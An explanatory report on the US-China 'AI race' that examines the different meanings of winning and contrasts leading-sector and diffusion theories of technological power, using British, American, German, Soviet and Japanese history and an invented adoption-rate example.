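# The US-China "AI race": whether invention or adoption decides it, and how the race framing shapes policy

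## What people mean by an AI race, and two accounts of how technology makes countries powerful

In July 2025 the White House published a national policy for artificial intelligence (AI) that begins by saying the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It then says that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits, and mentions that America won the space race (reproduced in *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025, an edition annotated by CNAS, a Washington think tank). The rival is China. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, President Trump said the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Two months later, as Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, prepared to meet in Shenzhen,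 people were still asking who was winning, according to *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026).

The race framing describes AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. People who use it seldom say what would count as winning. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reported that supporters of the idea speak together of research breakthroughs, technical standards and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), though these are different goals. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, counted five races between the United States and China and thought the United States was ahead in only one, and only narrowly.

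### Four contests under one word

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, said in a podcast that most people who talk about the race mean the race to the frontier (Chivvis and Kahl, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, 2025). A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the frontier moves whenever a company releases a better one. Winning usually means being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people.

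There is no agreed test for that. Kahl sets the bar at the level of the smartest humans across a wide range of mental tasks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology researcher at the Asia Society, sets it at the level of the average person. A country could reach Graylin's bar well before Kahl's. In the meantime, people compare the two countries by two proxies, the quality of their best models and their stock of compute, meaning the chips and computing capacity that train and run AI models. In November 2025 Kahl estimated that the leading Chinese companies were about six months behind on models, and that about 75% of the world's high-end compute was in the United States or held by American firms, against about 15% for China.

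People disagree about whether a lead of months is worth much. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations asked what the first country to reach AGI could do in half a year that would leave it in a categorically different position. Those who want to get there first answer that the lead might become permanent (a "decisive strategic advantage"). *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper critical of the idea, lists some people who hold this view. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Chinese officials seem to want something else. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that they aim to use AI to improve a wide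 range of industries and services, though some Chinese companies talk about AGI.

That aim belongs to another contest, over who uses AI most widely at home. The prize is higher productivity, meaning more output for a given amount of labour, or of labour and capital together. A country gets ahead when AI raises its productivity more than it raises its rival's, even if the models were invented elsewhere. This contest has no end date, and both countries can gain at once. James Lindsay, Graylin's host, doubted that anyone could be said to have won the electricity race. China has set adoption targets of 70% and later 90%, which are the nearest thing to a finish line.

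The White House has been more specific about a third prize, the world market. In September 2025 Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser on AI, defined the race as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, which the industry calls the stack. "The metric is market share," he said, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). David Sacks, then the president's chief AI adviser, had already said in a panel discussion that if American companies held 80% of the market in five years "it means we won", and that if Huawei held 80% something had gone very wrong, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*.

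Sacks has used the 80% figure in two ways. In remarks quoted by the news site MeriTalk, he meant 80% of global compute, while Kahl and Mitre quote him on 80% of the world using American technology. Which country leads can depend on the measure. Chan testified in April 2026 that American companies earn far more from their models, while Chinese models lead in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Most leading American models are available only as a paid service, whereas many Chinese ones are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the fragments of words that models process, but Axios noted that this would be hard to do for Chinese systems.

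The market contest can also conflict with the frontier contest. Amodei argued at the same Axios event that selling American chips to China, even older ones, defeats the purpose because the chips help improve Chinese models. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its progress. Both men want America to win, but they disagree over whether these sales help.

Military use is the last of the four. In a January 2026 memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He called cycle time and adoption rates the "decisive variables" and asked for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. So the military race is largely about use as well. The Foreign Policy Research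 Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) takes this view of both countries, and describes Chinese military AI as an adoption contest that outsiders often mistake for a technology contest. It cites a Georgetown study of 2,857 Chinese military contract notices from 2023 and 2024, in which state-owned firms dominate but a growing number of unconventional suppliers also win work. Winning the military race would mean fielding useful systems faster than the other side, which neither government can check directly short of a war.

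Kahl and Mitre's fifth race is a race to the bottom, in which each side cuts corners on safety to keep up with the other. They want both sides to avoid it.

Of all these, only the race to AGI has anything like a finish line. Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing, the single event that settled the space race. They also argue that a military race could end for good only if the leader used its advantage to disable or subjugate the loser, an outcome the word "race" does not suggest. Kahl similarly distinguishes a race from a competition, which is a process, and says Washington has no agreed picture of how its competition with China should end. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, would rather each country try to "win the AI future", a phrase that covers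 spreading the technology as well as inventing it.

Still, coming first has sometimes mattered a great deal. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy piece, grants that the Second World War would have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first. He is less sure that coming second or third made much difference during the Cold War. He thinks the aptness of the race metaphor depends on whether AI will be a weapon that eclipses nuclear arms, and on whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival or a long contest for advantage.

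### Two accounts of technology and power

Political scientists disagree about how new technology makes one country stronger than another, a question that matters a good deal to the economic side of the rivalry. One school, associated with Robert Gilpin and with George Modelski and William Thompson, emphasizes leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries such as chemicals in the 1880s. Daniel Drezner, whom the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, summarizes this school's view as being that great powers have risen "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors."

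Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued against it in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He writes about general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, are useful in most industries and prompt further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and Kahl, among many others, puts AI in the same class. Ding argues that countries gain power through diffusion, the spread of such a technology into everyday use across an economy. (American officials often use the word differently. Sacks meant the sale of chips and other technology abroad, and the Biden administration's "AI Diffusion Framework" was a rule restricting chip exports.) Ding compares the two accounts on four points.

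| | Leading sectors | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while the new industry is growing fastest | Late, often decades after the invention |
| Where the advantage lies | In inventing first and keeping rivals out | In adopting faster and more thoroughly |
| How widely growth is spread | Concentrated in a few new industries | Dispersed over most of the economy |
| Which institutions help | Those that produce top researchers and firms in the new industries | Those that give many ordinary engineers the skill to apply the technology |

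The rows are related. If most of the benefit of electricity came from making electrical equipment, it would go to the few countries with firms that could make it, it would be largest before others learned how, and a government would do well to back its best laboratories. If most of the benefit came instead from factories that ran on electric motors, it would have to wait for thousands of owners to rebuild their plants, and it would go to the country with enough competent engineers to help them. Ding uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the schools, training and professional bodies that supply those engineers, and "diffusion deficit" for the problem of a country that invents well but adopts poorly.

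Leading-sector thinking implies that countries should race to the AI frontier and, because it emphasises monopoly, compete for world market share. Ding's account implies that they should concentrate on using AI in their own economies. It also implies that a country could supply AI to every other country and still fall behind, if its customers used the technology better than its own firms did.

In a 2025 podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, Ding said that he does not try to explain everything about why Britain became a great power in his book. He asks how technology, if it drove Britain's rise, enabled the country to lead in productivity. Turning productivity into military strength or influence is a further step, which a government can take well or badly. Neither account deals with an AI that speeds up its own improvement, which many advocates of reaching AGI first expect.

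### An invented example

A hypothetical example with invented figures illustrates the diffusion account. Country A starts using a new technology in year 0, and another 1.5% of its economy adopts it each year. Country B starts five years later, but another 3% of its economy adopts it each year. In both countries, full adoption would raise productivity by 40%, and partial adoption would raise it proportionally.

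| Year | A: share using it | B: share using it | A: productivity gain | B: productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 15% | 15% | 6% | 6% |
| 20 | 30% | 45% | 12% | 18% |
| 30 | 45% | 75% | 18% | 30% |

A's five-year head start is gone by year 10. If the two countries began with equal productivity, B's is about 10% higher than A's by year 30 (1.30 divided by 1.18). B's cumulative gains pass A's shortly after year 17, making up for the output B missed at the start.

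The result depends on the gap between the two adoption rates. If a country starts *d* years late and adopts at rate *b* while its rival adopts at the slower rate *a*, it draws level in year *d* × *b* / (*b* − *a*). If B adopted at 2 points a year instead of 3, it would need until year 20, and at 1.5 it would never catch up. B's lead is also temporary. B reaches full use just after year 38, when A is at 57.5%, and A then closes the gap by around year 67. On Ding's account, B would still be the more productive economy for decades.

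A believer in leading sectors would dispute the example's assumptions more than its arithmetic. The example assumes that B can buy the technology freely and keep everything it gains. Suppose instead that the two economies are the same size, and that A's firms own the key patents and collect a third of B's gain in fees. In year 30, A's income is then up 28% and B's only 20%, so the inventor is ahead. A could also refuse to sell the technology, or use its early profits to invent the next one and get another five-year head start. The example also assumes that B adopts faster, which is the kind of difference Ding sets out to explain. His evidence comes mainly from Britain, Germany and the United States in the industrial revolutions.

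## Britain, Germany and the United States in the industrial revolutions, 1780–1914

Ding's doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), sets out the historical evidence for his account and covers the same three cases as his 2024 book. He wanted to trace what happens between a burst of invention and a change in which country leads the world economy, and he found only two periods in which both occurred: 1780–1840, when Britain pulled ahead of the Netherlands and France, and 1870–1914, when the United States overtook Britain. He left out older changes of leader, such as the one from Portugal to the Dutch Republic, because new technology played little part in them. His third case is Japan, which did not overtake the United States.

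Two cases are too few for statistics, so Ding used process tracing, which meant setting out what each account implies about the order of events, the location of the inventions and the spread of the gains, and then checking the historical record. He chose cases that ought to suit his opponents, because an explanation that fails on its own best example is unlikely to do better elsewhere. The years from 1870 to 1914 are the standard example of the leading-sector account, because new electrical, chemical and steel industries appeared early in the period, Germany excelled in them, and Britain had lost its lead by the end.

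For this period, the leading-sector account predicts that the new industries raised American productivity before 1914, that most of the growth occurred within them, and that the rising countries made the main inventions and profited from exporting the products. Ding expected the inventions of the 1870s and 1880s to add little to productivity before 1914. He attributed the gains before then to machine tools, which American workshops had been improving since the 1840s, and expected those gains to appear in many industries.

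### Britain, 1780–1840

The famous British inventions date from the 1760s to the 1780s. They include the spinning jenny, James Watt's steam engine and Henry Cort's puddling process, which made wrought iron cheap. Britain's economic lead came later. Dutch income per person was about 35% higher than Britain's in 1760, and Britain first passed the Dutch in 1808. British industrial growth sped up after 1815, from about 2% a year to a peak of 3.8% by 1825.

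Cotton fits the leading-sector account best, since it grew very fast and sold mostly abroad. It rose from 1% of Britain's major exports in 1750 to almost 40% in 1801. But its growth had begun to slow by the 1780s, and in 1815 it made up only 8% of industrial production. Ding cites an estimate that cotton accounted for 43% of the rise in exports between 1800 and 1860 but only 8% of the rise in national income.

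Chris Wellisz (2024), reviewing Ding's book in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, repeats its point that textiles explain only a small part of Britain's productivity gains. This slightly understates cotton's role, since estimates of its share of all British productivity growth between 1780 and 1860 run from 15% (Deirdre McCloskey) to 25% (Nicholas Crafts), which is a lot for one industry. The two historians disagree more about trades outside farming and the modernised industries, which McCloskey credits with 46% of the growth and Crafts with 10%. Ding sides with McCloskey because Crafts had lowered the national total without lowering the figures for the modern industries, which left less growth to credit to the other trades. Crafts later conceded that these trades might have improved more than he had allowed. McCloskey's view is also supported by British exports of other manufactures, including glass,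 carriages and arms, which kept pace with cotton in the first half of the nineteenth century. That would have been unlikely if those trades were stagnant.

Ding thinks iron and the machinery made from it mattered more than cotton. Iron made up only 2% of manufactured exports in both the mid-1810s and the mid-1830s, but it was important because of what other British industries did with it. Foundries used cheap iron to build machine tools, such as lathes and boring mills, which cut or shape metal. Engineers used those tools to build machinery for printing, farming, food processing and textiles. The tools remained crude until about 1815 and then improved quickly for two decades. Mechanical engineering's share of British patents rose from 18% in the 1780s to 34% in the 1830s, about the time Britain was pulling ahead of its rivals.

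Steam power spread too slowly to explain Britain's lead. Manchester, a centre of the cotton trade, had only about 32 steam engines in 1800, a quarter of a century after Watt's engine went on sale. High-pressure engines did not become economical in textile mills until the 1840s, and even in the 1870s farming and most services hardly used steam. Watt's firm sold just 110 engines to foreign customers in fifty years, so monopoly profits from abroad cannot have been large. Ding found in the thesis that the factory system, which Wellisz also credits, spread slowly outside textiles as well. Small workshops still dominated the metal trades in the early nineteenth century.

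France also produced inventions, including the Jacquard loom, chlorine bleaching and a continuous papermaking machine. According to the historian Peter Mathias, news and examples of the most dramatic machines crossed the Channel quickly, but France lacked "diffused average technology", the ability of ordinary workshops to install, adjust and mend them. Two French visitors who admired British ironwork in 1786 called it one of the most essential trades and the one in which France was most deficient. Britain tried to protect its lead by banning exports of most machinery until 1825 and forbidding skilled workers to emigrate. The bans mostly failed, because smugglers shipped machines in parts and craftsmen left anyway, even for enemy countries in wartime. France still fell behind, which suggests that Britain did not stay ahead by keeping its inventions to itself.

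#### Mechanics' institutes

Britain at first had too few people who could do this work. Millwrights, who built and repaired mill machinery, could not meet the demand, and from the 1820s many societies formed to train and connect a new class of mechanics. The best known were the mechanics' institutes, of which Britain had about 700 by 1850. By then the country had 1,020 associations for spreading technical knowledge, with some 200,000 members. Universities contributed little. Of 498 British applied scientists and engineers born between 1700 and 1850, 329 had no university education and only 50 had been to Oxford or Cambridge. France had better elite schools, but they trained few people for industry. Up to the mid-1830s, only a third of graduates of the École Polytechnique, the most famous of these schools, went into the private sector.

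The argument about the institutes is the weakest part of the British case. The membership figures date from the middle of the century, when Britain was already well ahead. Britain also had many skilled workers before the institutes existed, because its makers of watches and navigational instruments had been training precision workers for generations. The institutes probably enlarged and connected this workforce more than they created it. The contrast with France was also less sharp than it looks. Ding notes that by the 1860s, graduates of the écoles d'arts et métiers, a lower tier of French technical schools, made up about 40% of France's trained engineers and technicians. He does not try to explain why British institutions responded to the demand for mechanics sooner than French ones.

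### Who overtook Britain

Writers on the second industrial revolution have concentrated on Germany, partly because they wanted to explain the First World War. Germany's total output did pass Britain's, and was about 14% larger in 1913. But Ding's argument concerns productivity, in which the United States overtook Britain while Germany only narrowed the gap.

| Output per worker (Britain = 100) | United States | Germany |
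|---|---|---|
| About 1871 | 89.8 | 59.5 |
| About 1891 | 94.1 | 60.5 |
| About 1911 | 117.7 | 75.5 |

These figures, which Ding takes from the economic historian Stephen Broadberry, cover the whole economy. In industry alone, Germany passed Britain before 1911. The American lead is less clear when output is measured against labour and capital together. On that measure, the United States was still at a little over 90% of the British level in about 1910 and was ahead by nearly 10% in about 1920. Ding mentions this and warns that estimates of capital from the period are poor. The other measures agree with the table. On income per person, the United States caught up with Britain in the 1880s and had a substantial lead from about 1900.

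### Dyes and steel

German chemical firms were the first to bring scientific research into production, and they came to dominate synthetic dyes. In 1913 Germany made 140,000 tons, more than 85% of the world's total. German universities produced about two-thirds of the world's chemical research in 1890. Under leading-sector theory, such a country should become the most productive in the world.

The United States had only seven dye makers in 1914, and its entire chemical output in 1905 was worth $92 million, compared with about $330 million for tobacco. Germany's success in dyes did not depend on being first to invent. The first process for making a violet dye from aniline appeared in Britain, but German firms perfected it for profitable production.

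Steel is a harder case for Ding because it grew at the right time. American steel output went from a fifth of Britain's in 1871 to 4.6 times as much in 1912, and by 1914 Germany made more than Britain, France and Russia combined. Ding replies that these totals combine different kinds of steel. German mills made cheap steel and exported much of it at dumping prices, some of it to British firms that worked it into better steel and re-exported it. Britain specialised in a more expensive grade, and in 1890 it made about four times as much of it as Germany. He cites research that found little difference in productivity or know-how between the two industries. He also points out that Britain exported more steel than either rival in 1922, but that is a poor year to choose because Germany had lost the First World War only four years earlier. The evidence on the different kinds of steel is better,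 and it shows that total tonnage is a poor guide to which country was more productive.

Ding also counted major innovations by country, from a widely used list that includes 29 made between 1850 and 1914 in chemicals, electricity, motor vehicles and steel. The list credits nine to Germany, six each to Britain and the United States, five to France, and the other three to several countries. No country came close to a monopoly, and the United States, which became the most productive, was not the most inventive in these fields.

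### Electricity

The first practical electric generators for industry appeared in the 1870s, and by 1900 the United States had far more miles of electric tramway than any other country. Electricity raised the productivity of American factories only decades later, because owners had to change the layout of their buildings to benefit from it.

In 1880 a typical factory had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned a long overhead shaft connected by belts to every machine. When owners first bought electric motors, they usually put one large motor where the steam engine had stood and kept the shafts, so the whole system still had to turn even if only one machine was working. From the 1890s some new factories gave each group of machines its own motor, which wasted less power. The last step, unit drive, put a separate motor on each machine.

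Unit drive removed the shafts altogether. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and could extend a plant without taking down and rehanging the shafting. But they had to wait for toolmakers to design machines that ran on their own motors and for power companies to supply cheap current, while engineers argued for years over whether unit drive was worth the cost. It became the usual method only in the 1920s.

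The numbers follow the same course. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the horsepower in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 55% in 1919. Crafts estimated that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to the growth of American income per person between 1899 and 1929, and 0.98 points in the last ten of those years. A separate study compared American counties by how many electrical patents their inventors took out. It found no significant effect on local growth before 1914. So the most celebrated technology of the period, and the one people now most often compare with AI, came too late to explain why the United States overtook Britain. (A later section takes up whether AI will be as slow.)

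The internal combustion engine came even later. The United States had only 8,000 cars in 1900, and Henry Ford's moving assembly line started in 1913.

### Machine tools and interchangeable parts

The technology that Ding thinks did explain it was more than a generation old by 1880. With accurate machine tools, a workshop can make parts similar enough to fit any copy of the product without workers filing each one. Contemporaries called this the American system of manufactures, but it originated in Europe, and the US War Department took it up after 1800 because it wanted better muskets. *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910* describes early American toolmaking as small jobs for particular customers, such as government musket contracts, and mentions that one historian dates the industry's beginning to 1850.

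After that the method moved into consumer goods. Ding relies here on Nathan Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, which follows the new tools from sewing machines to bicycles and then to cars between 1880 and 1910. Makers of sewing machines and bicycles had to turn, drill and mill small metal parts with the same accuracy, so a toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the next. For example, the Rhode Island firm Brown and Sharpe developed the universal milling machine in the early 1860s. By 1867 the firm had sold it to 27 manufacturers of goods from ammunition to jewellery, and to 31 other toolmakers. The maker of the McCormick reaper, a harvesting machine, fully adopted interchangeable parts in the early 1880s. Makers of typewriters, clocks, boots and locomotives also took up the special-purpose tools.

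The number of American workers in jobs that could use machine tools grew from 95,000 in 1850 to almost 1.5 million in 1910. The tools also became more general, with the share of lathe patents covering designs useful to many industries rising from a third before 1865 to 60% after 1900. Yet the toolmaking trade stayed small. In 1914 its 409 firms sold about $31.5 million worth of tools, around a sixteenth of the value of American car production, so anyone looking for large, fast-growing industries would have overlooked it.

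Throughout the period, Britain made better machine tools than the United States but used them less widely. British engineers who toured American workshops in the 1850s came home worried because they had seen Americans in nearly every trade building machines for single operations. By 1907 American factories used more than twice as much power per hour worked as British or German ones. British firms reluctantly began to accept American methods in the 1890s, when the bicycle made the milling machine popular in Britain.

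American productivity growth was also spread across many industries, as Ding's account implies. Nearly 60% of a sample of 80 manufacturing industries improved steadily between 1899 and 1909. The industries that grew out of the great inventions (chemicals, electricity, the combustion engine and modern communications) accounted for only 29% of the growth in output per unit of labour and capital. This is strong evidence against the leading-sector account, but weaker evidence for the importance of machine tools, because construction and the wholesale and retail trades were among the largest contributors and shops do not use machine tools.

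### American engineers

The United States led in the number of ordinary engineers, although Germany and Britain both had better scientists and American workers in 1913 had spent no longer at school than British ones. The Morrill Act of 1862 paid for colleges that taught agriculture and the mechanical arts, and the number of engineering schools rose from six that year to 126 in 1917. In 1906 the United States had about 14,000 engineering students, roughly ten times as many as Britain, where mechanical engineers still learned mainly as apprentices. Technical high schools and bodies such as the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia also taught machinists. The country had fewer than half as many machinists as blacksmiths in 1870, but nearly twice as many by 1910.

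Professional societies helped firms learn from one another. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, founded in 1880, and the Franklin Institute promoted common standards, including those for screw threads, so that a part or method from one workshop would work in another. No single firm had much reason to pay for this, since most of the benefit went to others. The German engineers' association worked mainly on safety standards at first, and Germany had no national movement to standardise machine parts until the First World War.

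Chemical engineering is a second example, though it belongs mostly to the years after 1914. Nineteenth-century industrial chemistry dealt with products one at a time, so an expert in dyes had little to offer a sugar refinery. In the 1920s the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built its teaching on "unit operations", the few basic steps that make up any chemical process, such as condensation, crystallisation and electrolysis. A student who learned to control condensation could do so in an oil refinery or a food factory. The method spread chemical processes to makers of glass, paper, ceramics and metals. Germany had the leading chemists but was slow to train chemical engineers as a distinct profession. The United States gained its advantage by recognising the new profession and teaching it early, while still behind in the science.

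This evidence supports Ding's argument well in the comparison with Britain, but less well in the comparison with Germany, whose technical colleges also trained thousands of engineers. For Germany, he has to rely mostly on standards and professional societies, which are harder to measure.

### Rival explanations

Long before Ding, economic historians had offered other explanations for the American lead, and some fit the same facts. One is the size of the American market. A machine that does a single operation is worth buying only if a firm will use it many times. If a hypothetical machine costs $1,000 more than an ordinary one and saves five cents on each part, it pays for itself after 20,000 parts. A firm that makes 100,000 parts a year recovers the money in ten weeks, while a firm that makes 5,000 needs four years. The American economy was 1.2 times the size of Britain's in 1871 and 3.4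 times in 1913, so more American firms made enough parts to recover the money quickly. Ding points out that the United States earned only 8% of its national income from foreign trade in 1913, against 26% for Britain, and treats this as evidence against monopoly profits from exports. The figures fit an explanation based on the home market equally well. But size cannot be the whole answer, because Germany's economy was also larger than Britain's by 1913 and remained less productive.

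Gavin Wright argued in 1990 that American industry owed much of its success to minerals. By 1913 the United States was the largest producer of nearly every mineral that industry needed, and its manufactured exports had come to use more of them. Abundant minerals would help explain cheap metal goods without reference to engineers. Wright and Paul David later added that the minerals were abundant partly because Americans had surveyed for them and trained mining engineers. On that view, natural resources and skills are hard to separate, so the role of minerals weakens Ding's argument less than it might seem to.

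Labour costs are another possible explanation. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American employers turned to machines because free land made workers scarce and expensive. Robert Allen made a similar case for Britain, where wages were high and coal was cheap, so that a spinning jenny paid for itself there but not in France. The American productivity figures fit Habakkuk's argument. By 1911 Americans produced more per worker than the British but not clearly more for the same labour and capital, which is the usual result of replacing workers with machines. However, British engineers were already using machine tools to make interchangeable parts for textile machinery in the 1820s and 1830s, even though labour was cheaper in Britain than in America. High wages gave employers a reason to want machines, but they also needed people who could build and maintain them.

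Broadberry's work is a stronger challenge to Ding's argument. In a 1998 study he concluded that the United States overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming and improving its services. American factories were already more productive per worker than British ones well before 1870, and that lead changed little. If so, machine tools help explain why American factories were ahead, but explain little of why the whole economy moved ahead around 1900. Ding's partial answer is that machine tools made the reaper cheaper and better, which released farm workers, and that railways needed metal parts too. He does not show that these effects were large enough to explain the American lead, and he acknowledges that the industries using the tools were a minority of manufacturing, which itself produced less than a quarter of national income.

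Some historians doubt that the idea of a general-purpose technology is much use, and Alexander Field has asked whether economic history needs it. Published lists of such technologies disagree, and Richard Lipsey and colleagues class machine tools as a near miss because their use was mostly confined to manufacturing. Steam and electricity appear on nearly every list, but Ding concludes that neither did much for the country that was rising at the time. He credits iron machinery in one period and machine tools in the other. His account also allows a technology to arrive early or late depending on its age, so a critic could say that he chose whichever technologies matched the dates. However, he took his candidates from earlier scholars, which limited his choice. The evidence that steam and electricity spread slowly does not depend on classing them as general-purpose technologies.

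The case against the leading-sector account remains strong. Germany's dye industry did not make it the most productive country, Britain's cotton exports did not raise its income by much, and foreign sales were a small part of American growth. There is also good evidence that wide use of machinery mattered, though large markets and cheap materials encouraged American factories to adopt it.

Ding's claim that engineering education was decisive is less secure. Its best support is William Maloney and Felipe Valencia Caicedo's comparison of counties within the United States. Counties with more engineers in 1880 were more industrialised decades later, and the engineers had a stronger effect on incomes than on patents, as one would expect if they mostly helped people adopt machines. The counties shared a national market, so its size cannot explain the difference. Mineral deposits might explain it,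 as might engineers' tendency to settle where industry was about to grow. It is reasonable to treat skills as one of several causes, probably a larger one in the United States than in Britain.

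## The Soviet and Japanese challenges, 1950–2000

In the 1950s and 1960s, many Americans thought the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in technology, and in the 1980s many thought the same of Japan. Both countries were ahead in some fields, but neither became as productive as the United States.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957. A rocket that could do this could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and Americans soon feared that Soviet missiles would outnumber their own. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in the 1960 presidential election. Officials had little evidence either way because, as the CIA later explained, spies and aircraft could learn only so much about a police state with good air defences. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet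 Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, fewer than the United States, but Kennedy's government still enlarged the American missile force.

The fear was also economic. American estimates put the Soviet economy at about 40% of the size of the US economy in 1955 and 50% in 1965. In 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country would overtake the United States. A *National Intelligence Estimate* in the State Department's records for 1958–1963 stated that Soviet leaders probably believed power had shifted in their favor, partly because of their weapons and scientific achievements.

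The US government responded quickly. In 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) to fund long-term research, and Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. People still call an unwelcome foreign advance a "Sputnik moment", as some did when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model in January 2025.

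### The Soviet diffusion deficit

The Soviet Union looked formidable by the usual measures of research. In 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country, and American officials worried that it was producing about twice as many science doctorates as the United States. Ding thinks these measures misled people because they don't show how much of a country's research reaches its ordinary factories. He argues this briefly in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* and more fully in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), which is mainly about present-day China.

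Ding cites a comparison of countries in nine fields of technology, in which the Soviet Union did best at pioneering new methods and worst at spreading them through the economy. The ranking does not show how large the differences were, but CIA analysts reached a similar conclusion in 1969, when they judged that the average technology in use in every major branch of Soviet industry was behind that of the United States and Western Europe.

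The planning system explains much of this. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984) reported that Soviet incentives rewarded the quantity of output and so made people resist new technology. For example, a steel plant that shut for two months to install a better furnace would miss its annual target by a sixth, and its managers would have to answer for the shortfall before they saw any benefit. In a market economy, a competitor with a better furnace might have forced them to make the change.

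Importing technology was only a partial remedy. The CIA found that a Soviet plant generally took two to seven years from first showing interest in a foreign technology to running it, and that engineers seldom began developing a domestic version until the imported one was operating. According to *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a report on American export controls, buying technology has its most lasting effects only if the buyer can spread it beyond "one or two showcase locations" and build on it. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) described Mikhail Gorbachev as still urging Soviet industry to increase its supply of computers, microelectronics and automated machine tools.

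Soviet growth slowed from 5.7% a year in the 1950s to 2% in the early 1980s. American officials noticed the slowdown early. When the CIA reported growth of only 2.5% for 1963, President Lyndon Johnson sent a delegation to brief West European governments. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2014) took up the question, raised after the Soviet collapse, of why the experts had not seen it coming. Western analysts had recognised by the 1970s that Soviet productivity was stagnating, as Ding notes in his thesis, citing later work by Trachtenberg.

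The Soviet case fits Ding's account but is a weak test of it, because slow adoption was only one of the economy's problems. Central planning also wasted labour and materials in many ways. Ding left the Soviet Union out of his main cases because it was not at the forefront of electronics. The case also shows a limit of the diffusion account, since the Soviet Union remained a military superpower for decades by concentrating money and talent on a few projects. Ding called Sputnik a "mission-oriented" breakthrough in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, his conversation with Schneider. Fear of Soviet rockets was better founded than the expectation that the Soviet economy would come first.

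### Japan's lead in electronics

By the late 1980s, Japan worried Americans more than the Soviet Union did. In a 1990 *New York Times* poll, 58% said Japanese economic power threatened American security more than the Soviet military did. Henry Kissinger expected Japan to turn its wealth into military strength. David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg compared Japan's strategy in electronics with Germany's rise in dyes a century earlier. That rise had not made Germany the most productive country, which made the comparison less alarming.

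Ding's thesis describes the Japanese gains that caused the alarm. Japanese firms held 76% of the world market for dynamic random-access memory, the chips that hold a computer's working data. American firms lost world market share in 35 of 37 categories of electronics between 1984 and 1990, and Japan passed the United States in computer production in 1990. William Thompson, a leading-sector theorist, calculated that Japan's leading sectors had grown faster than America's since 1960 and named Japan the main challenger for world leadership.

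Many academics and officials urged the United States to copy Japan, where the Ministry of International Trade and Industry coordinated support for chosen technologies and large groups of allied companies worked together. The US government adopted some of this approach. In a 1986 semiconductor agreement, the Japanese government promised to stop its firms from selling chips abroad below cost and to help foreign chipmakers sell more in Japan. The following year, 14 American companies formed Sematech, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing, and the Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year.

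### Why computers did more for the United States

Japan then stopped catching up, even though it still led in many of these industries. Its output for a given amount of labour and capital had risen from half the American level in 1955 to within 5% of it in 1991. This measure grew by only 0.2% a year during the 1990s, and by 2009 it had fallen to 83% of the American level.

At first, computers did little for productivity in either country. In the 1960s companies used them for a few tasks, such as printing bank statements and managing airline reservations. Personal computers widened the range of uses in the 1980s, and the internet connected the machines in the 1990s. To benefit, firms also had to buy enough machines and reorganise their work around them, much as factories had done with electric motors. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in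 the productivity figures. American productivity growth picked up after 1995.

The two countries' computer and electronics makers improved at similar rates, but the industries that used their products, especially services, did not. The table shows how many percentage points those services added each year to growth in output per worker across the whole economy.

| | 1990–95 | 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
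| United States | just over 0.2 | above 1.2 |
| Japan | just over 0.6 | under 0.2 |

South Korea was behind Japan in developing new computer systems but passed it in computer use during the 1990s. Japan's computer-using industries began to improve faster after 2000, at least five years after America's did.

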